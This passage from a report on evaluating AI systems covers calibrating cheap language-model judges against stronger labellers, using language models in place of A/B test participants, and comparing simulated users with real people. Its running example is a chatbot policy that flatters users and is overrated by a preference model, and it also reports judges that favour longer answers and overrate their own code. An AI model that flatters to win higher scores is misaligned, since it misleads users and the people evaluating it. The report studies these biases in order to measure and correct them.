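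The correlation is high because better answers of either kind score higher, but the new policy mainly changes how many answers are flattering. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when improving the surrogate causes the outcome to improve on average.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives two conditions that together make the shortcut valid. *Surrogacy* means that knowing which version the user saw does not help to predict the reaction once the score and the known facts about the user are given. The example violates this condition, because an answer that scores 0.7 satisfies 68 per cent of users under the current system and 54 per cent under the candidate. *Comparability* means that the relation between score and reaction is the same in the new data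 as in the data used to learn it, and that both datasets cover the same range of scores and users. Neither condition requires the scores to equal human reactions, so a score on the wrong scale is fine if the developer can learn the conversion.

A developer can check surrogacy on old experiments, but Hsiao and colleagues point out that the result carries over to a new study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same there. They suggest calculating how much that relation would have to change before the new treatment became harmful. In the flattery example, the model predicts a gain of 0.07, so the gain disappears if the model overrates the candidate by 0.07 more than it overrates the current system. It actually overrates the candidate by 0.14 more. The developer wouldn't know this without new labels, but could judge whether an error of 0.07 was plausible.

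### Calibrating a cheap judge

In Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation method, a cheap language model, the *judge*, scores every answer. A more trusted and more expensive source, the *oracle*, labels a small share of the current system's answers. The developer uses these labels for *calibration*, adjusting the judge's scores so that they match the labels on average. The method learns this relation between scores and labels once, then checks it on each new system.

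The adjustment uses *isotonic regression*, which fits the labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose answers that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have average labels of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50. The last two labels are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and, if they are equally common, assigns 0.525 to both. Pooling leaves the overall average unchanged. A second version first combines the judge's score with the length of the answer, because language models used as judges often favour longer answers.

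Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 opening questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies answered every question:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, which served as the current system
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- an "unhelpful" policy that gave deliberately poor, confusing answers

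The experiment used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and, instead of people, GPT-5 as the oracle, which cost about 16 times as much. It therefore measures how well a cheap language model can be made to agree with a stronger one from the same company. Human judgments may be harder to match, since two models from one company may share biases that people do not have.

They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five shares of labelled answers, repeating each combination 50 times. The table gives averages over all runs for seven of the estimators. The typical error excludes the unhelpful policy.

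| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy identified | Typical error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| Reweighting with stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust with stabilised weights and length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| Direct method, raw scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
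| Direct method, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Reweighting ranked the policies no better than guessing. For the policies that differed from the current system, stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 per cent of the logs to more than 80 per cent. This hardly helped, because the logs contained too few answers like those the policies would typically produce. The doubly robust method gained nothing over the direct method for the same reason.

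Calibration cut the direct method's typical error by about three quarters but improved its ranking only slightly, since raw scores already ranked 91 per cent of pairs correctly. The ranking task was also fairly easy because four of the ten pairs included the policy designed to be bad, although the pair that differed only in random seed was close to a tie. With 5,000 questions and GPT-5 labels on 5 per cent of the current system's answers, the calibrated method ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything.

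With raw scores, the confidence intervals were much worse than the rankings. None of the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value, because they allowed for random variation but not for the judge's bias. Calibrating the scores but treating the calibration curve as exact gave intervals that contained the true value only 15 to 52 per cent of the time. A curve fitted to a few dozen labels is itself uncertain, so Landesberg and Narayan resampled the data 2,000 times, refitted the curve each time, and added the average remaining error on the labelled answers, much as in prediction-powered inference. The resulting intervals contained the true value 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The figures exclude the unhelpful policy, to which the calibration no longer applied.

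#### Auditing each policy

To check whether the calibration still applies, the developer labels another 50 to 200 answers from each candidate and tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average. Three of the four new policies passed this audit. The unhelpful policy failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own code were 0.065 too high even after calibration.

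An audit of this size detects large errors more reliably than small ones. In the flattery example, where labels are yes or no, an audit of 50 labels would detect the error of 0.16 about 60 per cent of the time, and one of 200 almost always would. But an audit of 200 labels would miss an error of 0.05 about 70 per cent of the time, and many product decisions depend on even smaller differences. When a policy fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating with labels for that policy or not reporting an absolute value. The developer could instead subtract the error found in the audit, but that would correct only the average.

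Deciding what counts as a bias also requires human labels. Taking length into account helped here, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports cases where removing a judge's preference for length did harm. On a collection of machine-written summaries, people, like the judge, gave longer summaries higher marks. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52 to 43 per cent.

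### Language models in place of test participants

Persson and colleagues at Spotify apply surrogate theory to A/B tests in which language models replace the participants. A language model predicts how users would respond to each version, and a calibration learned from earlier human experiments converts its predictions into expected human outcomes. The estimated effect is the difference between the two versions' average expected outcomes.

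The researchers tried this on an archive of 32,487 headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The researchers used 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions.

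Among real visitors, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39 per cent of the human effect. Calibration with a linear formula increased the predicted drop to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods gave 0.072 and 0.079, or 62 and 68 per cent of the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the data are too noisy to show whether that difference is real. The calibration also used real clicks on question headlines in other tests, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a new kind of change.

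Part of the shortfall can come from randomness in the language model's answers. If the noise in a single answer has the same variance as the signal, a linear calibration recovers half of the true effect on average. Averaging ten answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth and raises the share recovered to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few answers.

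#### Testing the assumptions

If surrogacy holds, calibrated predictions should have an average error of zero for each version in past experiments. To test this, a developer fits the calibration on some of the human data, applies it to the rest, and checks whether the average error differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Persson and colleagues fitted one linear and two flexible calibrations on 333 earlier headline tests and checked them on the 84 latest, pooling both kinds of headline. The linear calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the flexible ones passed at 1.6 and 1.4.

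Failing the test on old experiments is evidence against the calibration, but passing it shows only that the calibration worked for changes the company had already tried. The audit in Causal Judge Evaluation measures the same average error on the new candidate's own outputs, so it can find failures that old experiments could not reveal.

Their other tool deals with limited overlap between the human data and the simulated data. For each version, let TV be the *total variation distance* between the two sets of scores and user characteristics. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If outcomes never exceed B in size, then moving from one set of data to the other changes the calibrated effect by at most

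2B(TV₀ + TV₁)

where the subscripts stand for the two versions. Between the earlier and later headline tests, the distances were 0.828 and 0.821, so with B = 1 the limit is about 3.30. The actual change was at most 0.00013. A limit of 3.30 is useless here, since a difference between two click rates must lie between −1 and 1, and two such differences cannot be more than 2 apart. The distances were large partly because click rates had shifted over time for both kinds of headline, which cancels out when one is compared with the other. The limit also assumes that a given score still means the same thing in the new data, so it would not have detected the problem with the flattering chatbot.

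Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on language-model responses is "correct only by assumption", whereas a randomised test on people is correct by design. They recommend choosing the size of a human pilot study by weighing its cost against the expected cost of launching the wrong version. The pilot should be larger when a mistake would be expensive or the change is unlike earlier ones, and a large enough pilot is an ordinary A/B test.

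### What a small sample of labels misses

Labels for one policy's outputs do not correct the model's scores for another policy, so each candidate needs its own labels. With thirty candidates and 200 labels each, that means 6,000 labels. A developer might instead use the preference model to choose three finalists and label only those, which takes 600. But if the model underrates a good candidate, the developer may drop it before anyone labels its outputs, and the mistake will go uncorrected. The developer should also collect the finalists' labels after choosing them, because some of the highest scores out of thirty are likely to be due to luck or the model's errors.

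The sample must also be random. In another experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, the first of two answers won about 51 per cent of the comparisons. When they calibrated on a sample in which it won only 30 per cent, the estimates were 0.14 too low. A company that mainly labels conversations with complaints could make a similar mistake.

Detecting small differences between two versions takes far more labels than an audit provides. If about half of users are satisfied and the model does not help to predict which ones, the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point requires about 39,000 labels for each version, which is as many people as a live A/B test would need.

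Rare harms are even harder to measure. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of containing none. Finding none in that sample rules out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled answers, none of them dangerous.

A developer can label more of the answers that a model flags as suspicious, then give each one less weight to correct for the oversampling, but this works only for harms the model can detect. Suppose 10 of 100,000 answers are dangerous, and the model flags 100 answers, including 8 of the 10. People check all 100 and a random 1,000 of the others. There is about a 98 per cent chance that they find neither of the two remaining dangerous answers, and they then estimate that there are 8 in total. If they find one, it stands for about 100 answers, and the estimate rises to about 108.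 An average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when the model overrates answers to beginners and underrates answers to experts.

Some labels also arrive too late. A company that wants to know whether users will still subscribe in six months has to wait six months, and may have replaced the candidate by then. Persson and colleagues point out that predicting such outcomes with a language model takes two surrogates, since the model's output stands in for a short-term reaction, which in turn stands in for the long-term result. The assumptions have to hold at both steps. A preference model might correctly predict that users will approve of a flattering answer today, but those users might still cancel within six months.

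## Simulated users checked against live A/B tests

Human labels measure how people judge particular outputs, whereas a live A/B test measures what users do when a product gives them a new version of the system. Researchers can check a simulator against such a test by running simulated users on the old and new versions and comparing the predicted difference in a measure such as click rate with the difference among real users.

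An A/B test can check a simulator's predictions of direction, size or ranking. The simulator gets the direction right if it predicts the winner of the experiment, the size right if the predicted change is close to the measured one, and the ranking right if it puts several candidates in the same order as the experiment. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A simulator that multiplies every effect by ten gets the directions and the ranking right but every size wrong. One that predicts a 1 per cent gain for every change will usually get the direction right at a company where most changes help, but it cannot tell a good change from a bad one.

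### The sign-up screen of YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) simulates new YouTube Music users choosing artists they like. A new user scrolls through a list, selects some artists, skips others and presses "Done". A recommendation policy decides which artists to show next, based on the selections so far. Each user signs up only once, so the service cannot redo a first impression spoiled by a bad experimental policy.

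A simulated newcomer needs musical tastes, but real newcomers have no listening history to learn from. The researchers therefore took the artists that earlier users played most in the weeks after signing up, and treated those as the tastes each user already had at sign-up. The logs gave this assumption some support, since users selected an artist more often the more it resembled those they later played. However, selections at sign-up also shaped the first recommendations and therefore what people played, so later listening is an imperfect measure of earlier tastes. Hsu and colleagues expect this influence to shrink over longer periods as people search and explore.

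Two neural networks produce the simulated users. The first draws a location and a device type at the frequencies found in the logs, then generates a list of favourite artists one at a time, each depending on those before it. The second simulates the session. For each artist on the screen, it takes in the user's favourites, the earlier selections and skips, and how long the session has lasted, then outputs the probability that the user selects the artist and the probability that the user continues the session. The model assumes that people look at artists one by one and never go back. This assumption fits phones better than desktop computers, so the study covers only mobile devices.

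The simulated users interacted with YouTube Music's production software. Each had a test account, and the simulator requested the same pages that the app does. A separate data store held their selections so that these could not change which artists real users saw.

For the main test, the researchers trained the networks on logs from the old policy and simulated a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to select. They also ran a live experiment and examined the logs after YouTube launched the new policy. The table gives the changes relative to the old policy, with 95 per cent intervals.

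| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures, the simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did. But for selections, all three intervals include zero, and the simulated and post-launch intervals together mean the true effects could differ by about two percentage points in either direction. The result for artists shown is firmer because the simulated and post-launch intervals are both entirely below zero. The launch figures also compare users before and after the change, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected them.

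The simulation's narrower intervals account only for chance variation among simulated users, not for errors in the model. Hsu and colleagues count the narrower intervals as an advantage, though they acknowledge this limitation later in the paper.

They then used the simulator to choose between policies, comparing three new models for predicting selections. The model that did best in simulation raised the simulated selection rate by 1.15 per cent (−1.71 to 4.01). In a live experiment it raised the rate by 2.06 per cent (0.20 to 3.92), and YouTube launched it. This is the study's clearest success in predicting the direction of a live result, but the live experiment tested only the winner, so it cannot show whether that model was the best of the three.

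Another policy added a bonus for *coverage*, meaning how much an artist extends the range of music the user has seen. YouTube already gave this bonus a weight of 0.1, and the researchers simulated nine other weights between 0.001 and 10. The best, 0.2, raised selections by 2.35 per cent (−0.96 to 5.67), and the worst, 10, lowered them by 2.12 per cent (−5.62 to 1.39). All nine intervals included zero. With intervals this wide, even if none of the nine weights made a difference, the best would be expected to show a gain of around 2 per cent by chance.

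Three of the weights went to a large live experiment:

| Weight | Simulated change in selections | Live change in selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.35% ± 3.32 | +0.79% ± 1.98 |
| 0.05 | +0.84% ± 3.16 | +0.75% ± 1.22 |
| 0.001 | +0.07% ± 3.42 | −0.12% ± 1.88 |

The ranking matched, but a random guess would match one time in six, and the top two weights were only 0.04 points apart in the live data. The simulation got the order wrong for the number of artists shown. The researchers also split the live data into three periods and treated each as a small experiment. Each period produced a different ranking of the weights, and only one matched the ranking from the full data. Small live experiments can therefore give unreliable rankings too.

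### Counterfactual robustness

Hsu and colleagues call a user model *counterfactually robust* if it still predicts behaviour well under a policy that did not produce its training data. They say a simulator can be useful for this if its training data are reasonably varied and the new policy is not radically different from the old ones, but stress that neither condition guarantees it. The data may be varied because several policies produced them or because users and their circumstances differ.

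They consider both conditions met here, and one measurement supports this view. The model's score for separating selected artists from skipped ones was 0.763 on the training data and 0.760 on logs from the new policy. But the new policy still chose artists for the same screen, and it changed the outcomes by only about 1 per cent. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform with a redesigned screen or a different way of asking about taste.

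Both conditions can also be met to varying degrees, and the paper sets no threshold for either. Hsu and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representation of users to measure how far a new policy is from the old ones, but they expect this distance to be hard to estimate.

### Shoppers played by language models

Language models can react to a web page or an advert that no user has seen, so they can simulate responses to larger changes. Persson and colleagues describe an early example, AgentA/B, in which 1,000 language-model agents browsed two versions of Amazon's website, and the effect on their behaviour was in the same direction as for people. Estimating how often such agents are right takes many experiments.

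#### Shop redesigns

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 online shops hosted by Shopify, the researchers' employer. Each shop had changed its theme, which controls its layout and appearance. The researchers sorted each shop's past visits into five groups and used these to give the agents shopping goals and personas, including price sensitivity and how much they explore. The agents, 600 per shop, then browsed both versions in a real browser, and the researchers compared the change in how often agents and real shoppers added something to the cart.

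The agents got the direction right in 69 per cent of shops, averaged over two runs, and the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.64. When the agents had shopping goals but no personas, the figures fell to 52 per cent and 0.27. With personas borrowed from similar shops, they were 62 per cent and 0.27. Agents without a memory of their earlier steps got the direction right in 55 per cent of shops, and more than half of them ran out of steps before reaching a decision.

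Castelo and colleagues compared shoppers before and after each change instead of running randomised experiments, and tried to exclude shops affected by sales, seasons or new prices. They also kept only shops where the add-to-cart rate had measurably changed and where the redesign showed up in the page's code. The agents read a text outline of each page and could not see images, so the benchmark leaves out purely visual changes, which are a large part of what a shop might want to test.

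The simulation was also unstable. Two runs with identical settings agreed on the direction of the effect in about 51 per cent of shops with 50 agents each and 73 per cent with 700. Repeated runs therefore disagreed with each other nearly as often as the simulation disagreed with real shoppers.

#### Marketing tests at Amazon

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used 67 past comparisons of marketing designs, including many with no clear winner. For each test, it used 1,000 agents, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part. Every agent judged both designs, which reduced the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 compared with splitting the agents into two groups.

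The agents predicted the direction correctly 70 per cent of the time. Always predicting a gain would have been correct 57 per cent of the time, and the agents leaned towards predicting gains. Hut and Masoero also estimate that if Amazon had repeated each experiment on real customers, only 69 per cent of the repeats would have agreed with the original. The simulation did as well as a second live experiment, but only because many experiments were too noisy to identify a winner reliably.

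A perfect simulator could beat that 69 per cent because it would add no noise of its own. If an experiment shows the true direction with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this to 0.69 gives p = 0.81. A simulator that always picked the better design would therefore match at most about 81 per cent of these results. The informative range runs from 57 to 81 per cent, and with 67 tests the uncertainty around 70 per cent covers nearly all of it. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement is not clear evidence that the agents can predict direction.

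The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. The average error was several times the typical real effect, because the agents reacted to differences between designs far more strongly than customers did. The raw predictions for the Upworthy headlines instead understated the effects. When Hut and Masoero sorted results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", simulation and experiment agreed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

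They corrected the predicted effect sizes by having agents predict customers' behaviour from before each experiment, which was already known, and fitting a curve from predictions to outcomes. On 16 experiments this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, so the typical error fell roughly ninefold. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because most real effects were tiny and any method that shrinks predictions towards zero would help. If each agent answers only yes or no, the correction also cannot change which design is predicted to win, because a rising curve multiplies the difference between designs by a positive constant.

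#### Personas from shopping records

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, also at Amazon, had a language model turn anonymised shopping records into 935 personas. They showed each persona screenshots of two designs and asked it to rate each from 1 to 10. The agents predicted the direction of the result correctly in 75 per cent of 20 tests that measured clicks and 80 per cent of 20 that measured subscriptions. Asking the language model once, without a persona, gave the correct direction in 45 and 65 per cent of these tests, respectively.

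The question format affected accuracy as much as the personas did. When agents rated each design separately, accuracy fell to 40 per cent for clicks and 45 per cent for subscriptions. Accuracy also varied by language model. Over all 40 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 78 per cent right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 70 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 60. The researchers chose the best question format using the same 40 tests on which they reported accuracy, so the reported figures are probably too high. Their tables also give the full system's accuracy on clicks as 70, 75 and 80 per cent in different places, a difference of up to two tests out of 20.

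They started with more than 90 tests and dropped those whose real outcome was ambiguous. The agents were right on 31 of the 40 tests that remained. A developer cannot filter new candidates this way, because nobody knows in advance whether a candidate's effect will be clear. If the agents were right on only half of the 50 or so dropped tests, their overall accuracy would be about 62 per cent.

The intervals in the next table reflect only the number of tests.

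| Study | Real changes | Direction right | 95% interval | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | 20 shop redesigns | 69% | 47–85% | 52%, no personas |
| Hut and Masoero | 67 marketing tests | 70% | 58–80% | 57%, always predict a gain |
| Benomar and colleagues, clicks | 20 marketing tests | 75% | 53–89% | 45%, no personas |
| Benomar and colleagues, subscriptions | 20 marketing tests | 80% | 58–92% | 65%, no personas |

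All but one of the simple alternatives fall within or just below the corresponding interval. The exception is clicks without personas, at 45 per cent, which is worse than chance.

#### Size and ranking

Fewer studies test size and ranking. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with Alibaba, compared simulators with one live experiment on two recommendation policies. A simulator the researchers had trained on real shopping sessions came closest to the live effect. With only one experiment, it is unclear whether the same simulator would come closest again.

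*AlignUSER* (2026) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) use 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform to measure the rank correlation between the number of pages that simulated and real users visited. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* creates one agent for each real participant and gives it only information from before the experiment, so that the outcome cannot leak into the prediction. If the correlation compares visit counts rather than differences between policies, a simulator can score well by predicting which experiments involved keen users, even if it cannot predict which policy they preferred.

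#### Using a predicted direction in a live test

A company can also keep the live experiment and use the simulation to make it more sensitive, as in the asymmetric test from *Augmented Hypothesis Testing*. The test's threshold is 1.78 standard errors in the predicted direction and 2.24 in the other. Benomar and colleagues prove that when the prediction is correct, the test detects an effect at least 75 per cent as often as a test for an effect in that direction only. When the prediction is wrong, it detects an effect at least half as often as an ordinary test.

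Typical losses and gains are both much smaller than that worst case. If an ordinary test would detect an effect 80 per cent of the time, a correct prediction raises this to about 85 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 71. The simulator has to be right about 65 per cent of the time to break even. At 70 per cent accuracy, the average detection rate is 80.6 per cent, so agents like those in the table would hardly change how many participants the company needs.

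### Scoring bonuses for watching adverts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a model of individual decisions instead of agents that browse. ByteDance, where most of them work, offers users of its video app Douyin small bonuses for watching adverts. A policy sets the size of each bonus. If a bonus is too small, users decline, and if it is too large, it costs more than the advert earns.

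Their scorer predicts the chance that an offer leads to an advert being shown, the chance that the user watches to the end, and the revenue if the advert appears. The expected profit from one offer is

profit = P(shown) × revenue − P(shown) × P(finished | shown) × bonus

Suppose an advert earns 6 cents each time it is shown, and viewers who finish it receive a bonus. With a 4-cent bonus, there is a 50 per cent chance of showing the advert, and 80 per cent of viewers finish it, so the expected profit is (0.5 × 6) − (0.5 × 0.8 × 4) = 1.4 cents. If a 5-cent bonus raises the chance of showing the advert to 60 per cent and the same share of viewers finish it, the expected profit falls to 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2 cents, even though more people watch.

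To evaluate a candidate, the scorer takes logged requests from users left out of training, replaces each real bonus with the candidate's, adds up the predicted profit for each user and averages over users. This is the direct method applied to a sequence of offers. The scorer's training data was unusually good because ByteDance had randomly varied bonuses by up to 50 per cent around its normal policy.

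The simulated users were checked against four live experiments run between March and June, each with more than 10 million devices per group. Total spending on bonuses stayed about the same within each experiment.

| Change of policy | Live change in profit per user | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model to reinforcement learning | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| To a different learning algorithm | −0.9% (not significant) | −2.4% |
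| Adding simulated training data | +8.0% | +8.2% |
| Removing the simulated data | −6.6% | −8.6% |

The scorer predicted the direction of all four effects correctly but overstated their size every time, by between 0.2 and 2.0 points. The three significant effects are much clearer than those in the marketing tests. Zhao and colleagues made the predictions in the table after the live experiments, though from data collected before them. They had also lost the original policy for the first comparison, so they used an imitation of it. Fitted Q evaluation, a standard alternative, also got all four directions right, so the experiments cannot show that the scorer is better.

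Zhao and colleagues list several effects that the score leaves out. Because it uses a fixed set of past requests, it cannot capture how a candidate's bonuses affect the user's later mood or behaviour, or how many further offers the user receives. It also omits long-term value, which the company monitors separately. In the last live experiment, offers per user rose by 22 per cent, which the scorer cannot represent. The scorer still predicted the direction of the result correctly, but a larger indirect effect could have reversed the result without changing the score.

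The scorer's accuracy also depends on the range of bonuses in the logs. When the researchers trained it only on bonuses within 20 per cent of normal and tested it on larger changes, its revenue error rose from 30 to 99 per cent. The policies also learned partly from another model with much the same inputs and targets as the scorer. If both models overrate the same bonuses, the policies will learn to offer them and the scorer will give those policies high scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates.

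### Which candidates reach a live test

These studies draw on experiments that companies chose to run. Teams seldom give live traffic to ideas they expect to fail, so past experiments contain few of the bad candidates that a simulator is supposed to screen out. Dropping unclear results, as Benomar et al. and Castelo et al. did, makes the sample even less typical.

Each study whose accuracy or profit figures appear above involved researchers from the company that could use the simulator, and used that company's own experiments. Outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose those experiments, and a company has little reason to publish a simulator that failed, although Hut and Masoero show that company researchers sometimes report unwelcome results. Benomar and colleagues also repeated part of their work using public ratings of books, jokes and films. Accuracy again rose with the size of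 the difference, but the ratings did not come from tests on a live product. For chatbots, OpenAI and Meta have instead compared forecasts with behaviour after release.

Once a company uses a simulator to decide which policies to test, live experiments can show which policies the simulator overrates but not which it underrates, because the underrated ones are not tested. Hsu and colleagues warn that development then drifts towards whatever the simulator predicts well.

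Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are better than the current system, and the simulator classifies 70 per cent of both good and bad candidates correctly. It approves 21 good candidates and 21 bad ones. The company runs 42 live experiments, and half succeed, compared with 30 per cent if it had chosen candidates at random. The simulator is useful, but it also rejected nine good candidates, and the company cannot tell this from the results of those 42 experiments.

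The rejected candidates may also tend to be those that help infrequent customers or under-represented groups. Hut and Masoero warn that such changes could fail in simulation because the agents imitate these people badly. In a sign of this problem, Benomar and colleagues found that personas based on heavy shoppers predicted clicks correctly in 75 per cent of tests, compared with 60 per cent for a more representative set. When a customer had fewer than about 20 recorded purchases, the language model tended to use generic reasoning. A company that chose its personas by accuracy alone would therefore pick the set that leaves out many of its customers.

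Hsu and colleagues recommend live-testing some of the policies that the simulator rates poorly, more often where its predictions are less certain. In the example, nine of the 58 rejected candidates are good, so testing ten at random would turn up one or two. That is enough to show that the simulator is rejecting good candidates, though estimating how many would take more tests.

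## Simulated users compared with real people

To find out how simulated users behave differently from people, researchers give both groups the same tasks with the same AI agent. They then compare what each group writes, how often the agent succeeds, and how each group rates the agent. Live A/B tests can show that a simulator predicted the wrong outcome, but not how its simulated users behaved differently from people.

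Two studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a language model normally plays the customer. The model receives written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and chats with an agent that can look up and change orders but must follow company policy. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave everything else unchanged.

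### Behaviour

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran all 165 tasks with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other. They also had 31 language models play the customer, including four that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

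Their *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, the simulator scores

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

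People wrote such short messages 29 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 1 per cent, so GPT-4o scores 200 × 1/30, or about 7, on that measure. The fifth score is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's, with the difference expressed as a percentage of the rating scale. For the last score, the researchers sorted tasks into five difficulty levels, averaged the gap in percentage points between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, and subtracted that average from 100.

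| Score | People, against other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 38.4 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 43.6 | 80.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 86.0 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **61.9** | **62.0** |

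DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. About two fifths of its shortfall against people comes from communication style and nearly a quarter from ratings, but only 4 per cent from success rates. A low index therefore doesn't always mean that a simulator gives misleading success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash came almost as close to people's success rates as another group of people did, despite an index of 61.9. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5, but its success rates were off by 17 points on average. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed would do better to use the success-rate score than the index.

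The simulated customers were generally too cooperative. GPT-4o used polite words in 49 per cent of its messages, while people did so in 15 per cent. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o tended to suggest another approach. The researchers counted these reactions by searching all messages for certain words, so some of the matches had nothing to do with an error.

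More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The index rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the small, older Claude 3 Haiku. The likely reason, according to *MIMESIS*, is that developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

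Telling a model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for real people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for real people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

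### Ratings and feedback

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's agreement with people was about average, but it rated the experience much higher than they did. Its average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

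The automatic database check also agreed poorly with people's judgments. Participants considered the agent successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. For example, it can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. But participants could also be wrong, such as when they didn't notice that the agent had changed the wrong order, so the disagreement does not show which measure is better.

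Simulated users are just as generous outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked a chatbot for help with planning trips, choosing gifts, cooking or learning a skill. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6 per cent of conversations and promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 96 per cent. People gave positive feedback in 25 per cent, made such promises in 14 per cent, and usually gave no feedback. People's messages were also about a fifth as long as the simulated users' messages. The two groups were similar in some ways; for example, both usually asked for a broad plan before going into details.

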